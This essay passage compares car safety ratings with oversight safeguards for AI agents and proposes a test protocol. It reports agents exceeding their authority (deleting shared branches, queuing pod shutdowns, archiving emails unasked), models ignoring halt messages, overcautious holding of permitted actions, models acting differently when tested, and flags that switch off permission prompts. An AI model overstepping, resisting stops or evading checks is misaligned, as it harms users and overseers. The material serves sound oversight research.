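- The share of bad actions refused shows how well the reviewer catches mistakes.
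- The share of good actions allowed shows how well the reviewer avoids blocking useful work.

Suppose an agent proposes the same 1,000 actions to two reviewers, and 20 of the actions are bad. Both reviewers accept the same share of the actions, but one catches nine times as many bad ones as the other.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
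| Good actions allowed | 968 of 980 (98.8%) | 952 of 980 (97.1%) |
| All actions accepted | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |

Both rates are necessary, because a person who refused everything would catch every bad action but make the agent useless. Usage logs can't supply either rate unless someone has identified which actions were bad. Researchers therefore use seeded errors, which are mistakes they insert deliberately to see whether people catch them.

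### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

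The testers were somewhat selective in what they approved. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts on average, and if the testers had refused prompts at that rate whatever the content, they would have caught about 3% of the dangerous commands. But they did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people might be more careful with a command that could delete their own work.

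The study doesn't report how many safe commands the testers allowed, so it measures only one of the two rates. Anthropic measured both for an earlier version of the classifier, using different data. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own traffic, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

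Before AI agents, research on security warnings and privacy notices found that repeated notices place a substantial burden on people, and that fatigue may make each additional prompt less effective (cited in Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Drivers similarly learned to silence Autopilot's reminders by nudging the wheel.

### Does asking less often help?

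If fatigue is the problem, an agent that asks less often should get more careful answers. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, 11 of them necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

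One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | User writes rules first |
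|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants asked to approve each action had the best record. They refused 142 of 238 unrequested actions and still completed 94% of the necessary ones. In the second group, the model correctly flagged every unrequested action, but participants approved nearly half of them, so passing a doubtful action to a person did not reliably stop it.

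The rules did not help much because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules may have made them feel already protected, but this is a guess.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group refused 68% of unrequested actions. Only seven of the 34 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

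The study doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day. Participants made decisions for only about two minutes, too short a time for much fatigue to build up. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, got worse over dozens of prompts. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later and without random assignment.

### Mistakes in finished work

Many users check what the agent has produced instead of approving each step. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the checks supplied with the task, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

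Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they had tried to check the code beyond running the supplied checks, such as by trying an example or asking the agent to review its own work. But this produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they misread it. In one task, the code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

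Outside the laboratory, some developers also treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct (Dhanorkar, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

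In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of this, but some participants said they checked more thoroughly after learning of a failure. The effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between, though the second figure is from only six people.

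Data from eye-tracking glasses did not reliably predict who would fix a defect, and neither did data from a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. Time spent on the task was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so a long session doesn't prove that someone checked carefully.

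A third of the tasks had a hidden defect and another third failed openly, which is probably a much higher failure rate than a modern coding agent's. That should have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. But the tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Do plans and explanations help?

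An agent can show its plan before it starts, so the user can correct a misunderstanding early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while it worked, some could do both and some neither.

Letting people edit the agent's plan improved results slightly when the plan was bad and made them worse when it was good. In one task, the agent had combined two actions into a single step and then carried out only one of them. Nobody got a correct result with the original plan, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. In another task, where the original plan was perfect, people who couldn't edit it got the right result 89% to 95% of the time, compared with 75% to 82% for those who could.

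Participants tended to trust the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. Claude Code users may make the same mistake, even though they reject 39% of plans. That rate shows that people engage with plans more than with individual prompts, but not that they reject the right ones, since they may just prefer a different approach.

Stepping in while the agent worked was more useful in one task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could correct it. But most people still ended up with the wrong trip, and the agent was much weaker than those of late 2026.

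A record of what the agent did might help people check the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web and lists its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

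The researchers then designed a clearer display. It listed what a correct answer required, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and showed the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve other people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the original for the other four. The counts below are unofficial, but they are the only ones that fit the published averages.

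| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time and may have reduced false alarms, but it did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in their judgment when they missed one. The green ticks may have contributed to this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The study had only 12 participants, so the exact differences are uncertain.

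In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised a web agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes already ticked to share personal data. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of these tricks, but some still worked, and supervising was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention.

### When the damage is real

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of a project from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent finds branches on the server whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

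The agent could not have deleted the shared branches if its account had lacked permission to do so. Anthropic does not say whether anyone approved the deletion, so we can't tell whether there was no prompt or somebody accepted one without thinking. A busy user could easily have approved a prompt that showed only the command. A prompt that listed the branches and showed that colleagues would lose them too would have been harder to misread.

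Summer Yue's lost emails are a clearer case of a missing prompt, because she never got the chance to refuse.

In another case at Anthropic, the classifier flagged Claude's commands before they ran. During a long session, Claude had tried to stop processes on about 2,000 "pods" (units of software running on a computing cluster) and lined up deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

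Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It examined only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and a model graded the damage. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In sessions that used the classifier, the figure was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. The figures don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions, but they show that it happens even when a person is approving the agent's actions.

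## Where does the comparison between cars and AI agents hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds well for the principles behind the car ratings and less well for what the ratings measure. An independent body could grade an agent's safeguards separately from its abilities and test how well they work when users are careless. But a driver has to be watching when something goes wrong, whereas an agent's user often has to understand finished work, and it is much harder to monitor whether people understand something than whether they are watching.

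### Earlier comparisons

Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026), in *Relational Archetypes*, note that earlier comparisons of autonomous vehicles with AI agents focused on levels of autonomy, and they look instead at how people and machines affect each other. A driverless car can help its passenger while competing with taxi drivers, and a coding agent can help a senior engineer while competing with junior ones. Safeguards for agents also have to protect people other than the user, such as a client who receives a mistaken email that they were never asked to approve.

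*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) uses the SAE levels as a precedent for grading systems by which decisions the machine makes, within what bounds, and who is responsible for failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows the "operational design domain", the conditions an automated vehicle is designed for, such as certain roads or weather. For an agent, such a domain would be the basis for restricting its scope.

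The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) warns that drivers' complacency matters to other sectors too, as coders and doctors start using automated "co-pilots". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA argues that neither language models nor self-driving software can understand a situation as a person would. The article adds that a car can kill, while a language model may only produce nonsense. The difference is smaller for agents, because they can delete files and spend money.

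These authors borrow the levels, limits or warnings from driving, but none appears to ask whether the safeguard ratings would also apply to AI agents.

### What carries over

IIHS grades a car's safeguards separately from how well it drives. This makes sense for agents too, since users have little reason to check an agent that rarely fails. But an agent's safeguards are harder to separate from its performance. In the Trajectory Labs test, the Claude models resisted nearly every hidden instruction even with no review of their actions. That resistance protects the user, but it is part of the agent's performance and doesn't show what would limit the damage if the model did make a mistake.

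IIHS also tests foreseeable misuse, such as covering the camera. Misuse of agents is just as easy to foresee. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with permission prompts switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A programmer who does this in an isolated test environment may be doing nothing wrong, and Anthropic offers both options. A rater could accept these options and still examine how much damage the product allows once someone uses them.

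Basic protections should stay on, as IIHS requires of emergency braking. Claude Code partly meets this standard. In its automatic mode, it ignores any user rule broad enough to let commands bypass the classifier, and Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. But those rules apply again if the user leaves this mode. Programmers probably more often have a good reason to remove a protection than drivers do, so a rating of agents would have to allow more exceptions.

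IIHS publishes its criteria, so carmakers know in advance what earns a good grade. AI developers could reasonably expect the same, but they can adjust software to a known test much faster than a carmaker can redesign a car. A rater can reduce this problem by publishing the criteria while keeping the individual test cases secret, as Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs did with Anthropic.

### Seconds on the road, hours at a desk

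A driver may have very little time to take over, but according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a person can need tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation that requires thought. So the driver has to be paying attention before the problem appears.

An agent's user often has much longer to respond than a driver does. Anthropic says engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leave research agents running overnight and review the finished code in the morning. An engineer can sleep while the agent works without neglecting oversight, as long as they understand the code when they review it.

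An agent can also hold an email or a deletion for as long as the user needs to think, whereas a car on a motorway cannot safely wait for its driver. Escalation could therefore work better for agents than for cars, if developers design agents to wait.

But some agents act too fast for anyone to step in, so a user may have even less time than a driver. Summer Yue could not reach her computer before her agent had deleted emails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that when software can repair a security flaw in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck and people will remove it. It proposes involving people only where they can intervene competently.

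### No counterpart to gaze

Drivers have to look at the road to supervise a car safely, because otherwise they can't see a stopped car. The BlueCruise crashes show that looking is not enough. The user of an AI agent doesn't have to watch it work, and can ignore it for an hour and then check its work carefully. Watching isn't enough here either, since a user can watch every step and notice nothing.

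Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming experiment. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "fix this".

The experiment's eye-movement results were contradictory. Overall, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a hidden defect than when they missed one (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another showed the opposite pattern.

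Pauses were more informative. On tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. But pauses would be a poor test of attention outside the laboratory, because people also stop typing when they leave the room.

Car cameras also measure only outward signs, so imperfect measurement alone is not a reason to reject the comparison. However, a long look away from the road is dangerous in itself, whereas no behaviour of an agent's user is known to be such a clear warning. Monitoring has a further drawback in the workplace, where employers could use data on how people review an agent's work to judge their performance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

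### Too many kinds of task

IIHS can learn a lot from tests on a few straight roads because motorway driving consists of a few similar tasks. Agents do far more varied work, so a result from one task may not apply to another. Even among six short programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found that the share of hidden defects people fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. A rater could make the same agent look safe or unsafe by choosing different tasks.

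One solution is for raters to compare how different agents handle specific actions instead of whole tasks. Booking a flight and tidying a mailbox have little in common, but in both cases the agent might spend money, send information, delete something or read private data.

This would work better for approval prompts and permission limits than for finished work, because finding an error in a contract or a program requires knowing the subject. There is little evidence from real workplaces. Dhanorkar notes that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

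### One person, many agents

A driver supervises one car, but a person using AI agents may supervise several. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight typically ran three at once, and one described spreading small jobs across 20 agents.

Nobody can read everything that several agents produce. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent generates 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Three agents working continuously would write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as one person could read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

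A better display helps people keep up with agents, but it may not help them supervise well. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a set of tools that included a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. With these tools, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

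Robotaxis are a closer parallel to AI agents than partly automated cars are. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. This ratio of about 43 cars per person is possible only because the cars don't need constant supervision. *Defining AI-Native Systems* explains that a vehicle at SAE Level 4 must be able to reach a safe state even when no human is available.

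Agents that run in large numbers need a similar ability to stop safely and ask for help. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing hundreds of agents as deciding where to direct scarce human attention, with escalation as a central mechanism. As one person runs more agents, checking whether that person is watching becomes less useful, and oversight depends more on how well the agents judge when to ask for help.

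However, robotaxis do not offer a rating to copy. An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies' safety practices for remote assistance varied widely and that the companies disclosed little about them.

### A product that keeps changing

The agent that a rater tests may differ from the one that people use. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. On HubSpot's platform, actions require approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act without approval. Claude Code's administrators can also choose the approval mode for a whole organisation. Car owners can change settings too, but an employer may change an agent's permissions without the employee knowing.

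*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how dangerous it can be to transfer a safety record from one setting to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX 8. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. The paper adds that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so component tests cannot establish that a whole system is safe.

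A rater can still grade what the developer controls, including the default settings and any protections that customers cannot remove. Employers would remain responsible for the rest.

Frequent updates can also make ratings out of date. Within three weeks, OpenAI replaced the version of Codex's reviewer that Trajectory Labs had tested. Software updates change cars too. Tesla, for example, has loosened its driver monitoring, and IIHS's 2024 grades do not reflect this.

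Retesting software may be cheaper than retesting a car, because a rater can rerun automated tests on each new version. But only studies with people can show whether users notice mistakes, and those studies take longer.

A car's safeguards should work the same way in a test as on the road unless the maker has programmed them not to. But AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

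### Counting the harm

Police reports and insurance claims are incomplete, but they let researchers check car ratings against real crashes. No equivalent records exist for agents. If an agent sends a client the wrong price, no police report is filed, and the company may never mention the error. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of 30 agents. The other 22 are not necessarily safer, since people may have examined them less closely.

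The data on agents could be better than the data on cars in one respect, though. Developers can log an agent's actions, so they could calculate how often harm occurs per thousand actions. US regulators lack the mileage figures to calculate a comparable rate for partial driving automation.

It is harder to decide what counts as harm for AI agents than for cars. A crash counts as harm whatever the driver intended, but deleting a file counts only if the user wanted to keep it. Anthropic therefore graded flagged sessions on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. Unless developers release comparable figures, outsiders cannot check agent ratings against real harm the way researchers checked the side-crash ratings.

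### Does grading supervision shift the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and news coverage emphasised human error. But the control room did not directly show how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on a different, misleading reading. Elish sees the same risk for people who supervise self-driving cars, such as the safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

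A rating of human oversight could make this worse by treating the user as the last line of defence. A developer with a good grade could point out that its agent asked for permission and the user clicked "approve". Kroll and colleagues argue that many approaches to AI safety already push responsibility onto consumers and front-line developers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly complain that users constantly hear that they must review and double-check but get almost no tools for doing so.

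Blame can also have financial consequences. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors divided fault among parties that included the AI system, then divided it again without the AI system. The AI system's share then has to go to somebody else. Shifting it to the company that deployed the system or to the user may increase what they owe, while shifting it to the victim may reduce the victim's compensation. The paper suggests holding companies liable for AI agents as they are for employees, so that they cannot use an agent's autonomy as an excuse.

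The best argument for safeguard ratings is that they shift responsibility towards the maker. IIHS marks down a car that fails to react when the test driver looks away. It assumes that drivers will lapse and grades what the manufacturer has done about it. Ralph Nader made a similar argument in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which, as Kroll and colleagues recall, challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Similarly, the NTSB faulted both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes but addressed its new recommendations to Ford and the federal government.

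The effect of a rating would depend on what it rewards. Giving credit simply for asking permission would encourage developers to collect approvals that they could later use against the user. Penalising prompts that hide an action's consequences or leave no time to consider them would put pressure on developers.

The European Union is due to apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages without having been careless, so a user's click of approval may be less useful to the maker as a defence.

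### Should automated monitors earn credit?

The strongest evidence for giving credit to automated monitors is Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with its classifier. The table shows how many of the dangerous commands each caught, calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

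Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. A rating based only on human approval would therefore have left out nearly all of the protection in this test.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also supports a role for automated monitors. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and it lists help from AI as an oversight method. It would relax approval requirements only for agents that have demonstrated their reliability.

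Automatic emergency braking in cars is a precedent for automated monitoring of AI agents. It brakes when the driver fails to, and it is proven to reduce crashes. But the driver is still supposed to be watching, whereas an automated monitor may replace the user's approval altogether.

Anthropic's own results also support the case against full credit. The earlier classifier that missed 17% of real cases began with a fast, more cautious filter. Anthropic found that this filter alone missed only 6.6%, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system. Developers therefore have to trade missed dangers against interruptions, and most users can't tell how a developer has balanced the two. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

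Relying on monitors may also leave people less able to step in when a monitor fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that extended use of automation weakens the skills oversight requires. They support automated checks as a supplement to human review, for matters that don't need human judgement.

Supporters and critics are partly comparing monitors with different kinds of human reviewers. The classifier did far better than testers clicking through prompts, but it might do worse than an expert who carefully examines each action.

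A fair rating would credit monitors for the harm they prevent, because oversight safeguards are partly meant to limit harm when people fail to supervise. But it should not count monitors as evidence that a person is supervising. The rating could score harm prevention and human supervision separately and, following Euro NCAP's balance principle, not let a strong score for one make up for a weak score for the other. A monitor may be enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, but a person should still have a real chance to refuse before an agent makes a large payment or changes a live database.

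## What would a rating of AI agents' oversight safeguards test?

A rating could test whether users catch an agent's mistakes, whether software blocks forbidden actions, whether the agent refers risky decisions to a person, whether people can stop it and undo its work, and whether its protections stay on. Researchers published tests of several of these in 2026, but nobody appears to have combined them into a rating of products.

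The protocol below is an unofficial illustration. No rater uses it, and its pass marks are judgements, not research findings.

| Category | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Real users work with the agent while testers plant errors | Seeded errors caught; sound work accepted | 70%; 95% |
| Scope | Testers send forbidden actions through the agent's software | Forbidden actions that take effect | None in 299 attempts |
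| Escalation | The agent carries out tasks with risky and routine steps | Risky actions referred to a person; routine actions interrupted | At least 90%; at most 5% |
| Escalation, no answer | The user ignores the agent's request | Risky actions taken anyway | None in 60 runs |
| Stopping and undoing | A user presses stop at a random moment, then tries to restore everything | New actions after the stop; reversible changes restored | None in 60 runs; 95% |
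| Lasting protections | Testers try every known way to switch a protection off | Ways that work without a clear warning | None |

### The closest existing proposal

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record, called a Profile, for each agent that a bank uses. The Profile covers how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The bank writes the Profile from its own evidence, then tests the agent in its own systems. An independent assessor can then run the same tests.

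A test must be able to disprove every statement in a Profile. For example, a claim about a control fails if the control appears in the documents but not in the running system. A claim that people approve the agent's actions fails if they accept them by reflex. Logs alone can't establish this, so a rater would also need to plant errors and check whether people catch them.

A Profile covers one agent as one bank has set it up, with its own tools and access rights. A consumer rating would make products easier to compare by covering each one as sold, but buyers would learn less about the agent in their own workplace.

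### Do users catch seeded errors?

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that tests of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes and whether they recover from failures, not just whether an approval prompt exists. It adds that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step.

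Testers should therefore plant errors in the plan, individual actions and finished work. For the mailbox agent, they might add a step that deletes old contracts, change the recipient of an email, or leave three invoices out of a summary. Sessions should include at least 50 prompts, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. The rater also has to count how much correct work people accept.

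No group of reviewers in the 2026 studies reached 70% overall, so every current agent might fall short of that mark. This would not justify lowering it, since no car earned a good grade for driver monitoring in the first IIHS ratings either. Lower grades, such as acceptable at 50% and marginal at 30%, would still distinguish between agents.

Measuring how often people catch planted errors is probably the most expensive part of the protocol, because it takes many participants. If 100 people each face one planted error and 70 catch it, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. To distinguish reliably between agents with true catch rates of 60% and 70%, a rater would need about 360 people per agent.

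### Does software block forbidden actions?

An agent may stay within its limits because the model follows them or because software enforces them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how reliably the model follows them. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 tasks from these cases. In their opening example, a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but the agent archives and deletes some itself.

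The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible and ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A rating that tested only attacks, as Trajectory Labs did, would miss much of the problem.

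A rater cannot just wait for an agent to misbehave, though, because the agent may not try often enough to test the block. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, placed a software gate between coding agents and a simulated service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in only five of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests.

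Testers should therefore bypass the model and send forbidden commands directly through the agent's software. Car testers similarly cover the camera themselves instead of waiting for a careless driver to do it.

Dhuri also tried to test whether a page of written rules would keep agents within bounds, but a script error prevented a fair comparison. Two of the rules conflicted on some tasks, and OpenAI's Codex followed the one that did not match the hidden tests. Its score on those tests unexpectedly fell from 99% to 68%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

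Testers also have to check what a command does, not just whether the user asked for it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In another case, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had requested. Testers can detect such side effects by comparing files, accounts and databases before and after each run.

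### Does the agent ask at the right moments?

A rating should test agents while they carry out tasks. Showing a model a proposed action and asking whether it would proceed costs less to run, but the answer may be misleading. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in both forms, and all ten stopped to ask the user less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

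This may help explain why another benchmark found models too cautious. Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, described 106 workplace decisions to models in 30 configurations. The models held back 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed, but allowed only 1.0% of those they should have held back. The models judged the actions without performing them. The actions they should have allowed may also have been harder to judge.

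A rater needs to count both failures to stop and unnecessary stops, because reducing one can increase the other. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), researchers told agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra then stopped correctly in 79% of the cases where it should have stopped, up from 23%, but continued correctly in only 67% of the cases where it should have continued, down from 82%.

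Pairs of nearly identical tasks can expose an agent that reacts to alarming words. An agent asked to clean up a folder might reasonably move a thumbnail image to the bin, where the user can recover it, but should ask before deleting it permanently. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but the rule made different decisions on the two tasks in only nine of 48 such pairs. An agent could therefore score well on average without responding to the details that matter.

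The rater also has to decide which actions are risky, and people disagree about this. Pochampally's three annotators all agreed on only 79 of 156 scenarios. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other raters, the share of needless holds rose from 28.1% to 41.1%.

A published list of actions that need approval would make the test fairer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests basing human intervention on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The list might include payments above a set amount, messages to people outside the company and permanent deletions. Agents should be able to follow such a list, since the three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules made the right decision at least 97% of the time.

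Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, but this does not prove that consulting the user caused it.

The user in that study always replied, but real users sometimes don't. In the illustrative protocol, the tester ignores the agent's request for a full day. The agent may carry on with unrelated work, but it passes only if the risky action has not happened.

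### Can people stop the agent and undo its work?

A stop button should work whether or not the model cooperates. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt message to six models while they worked on a simulated task. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. When the surrounding software ended the run as soon as the message appeared, all 120 trials stopped. Most of these models are now old, and current ones may comply more often, but a user who urgently needs to stop an agent shouldn't have to depend on its compliance.

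The rater should score the agent only on what it does after the stop, whatever it promises. In an earlier experiment, two OpenAI models acknowledged a halt message in the conversation every time but still finished the task.

In the undo test, testers save a copy of a mailbox or project, let the agent change it, and ask an ordinary user to restore it. They measure how much the user recovers and how long it takes. A sent email or a completed bank transfer may be impossible to undo, so the main protection has to be a block or an approval prompt before the agent acts.

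Some harm can be undone only if the agent prepares for it beforehand. When the approval system in *Shall We Approve?* blocked the destructive database update, the agent backed up the database and then ran only the part of the update the user needed. A rater could give credit for such backups if the user can find and restore them.

### Do the protections stay on?

Testers would try to weaken each protection through the settings menu, a command, a file in a downloaded project, a long conversation and the agent itself. If a user weakens a protection, the product should make the change obvious and keep showing it.

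Dhuri turned off the permission prompts in all four coding agents with options such as "--dangerously-skip-permissions" and "--yolo". The first option's name gives fair warning to the person who types it but does not help a colleague who later uses the same computer, so the screen should also show that the prompts are off.

Settings can also interact in ways that users do not expect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's settings file cannot switch on automatic approval. If the file includes that setting, Claude Code ignores it and starts in the built-in mode, which is now automatic approval, instead of the user's own default. If the handbook is right on both points, someone who had chosen manual approval could open such a project and start in automatic mode. A tester could check this in a few minutes.

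### Why three trials are not enough

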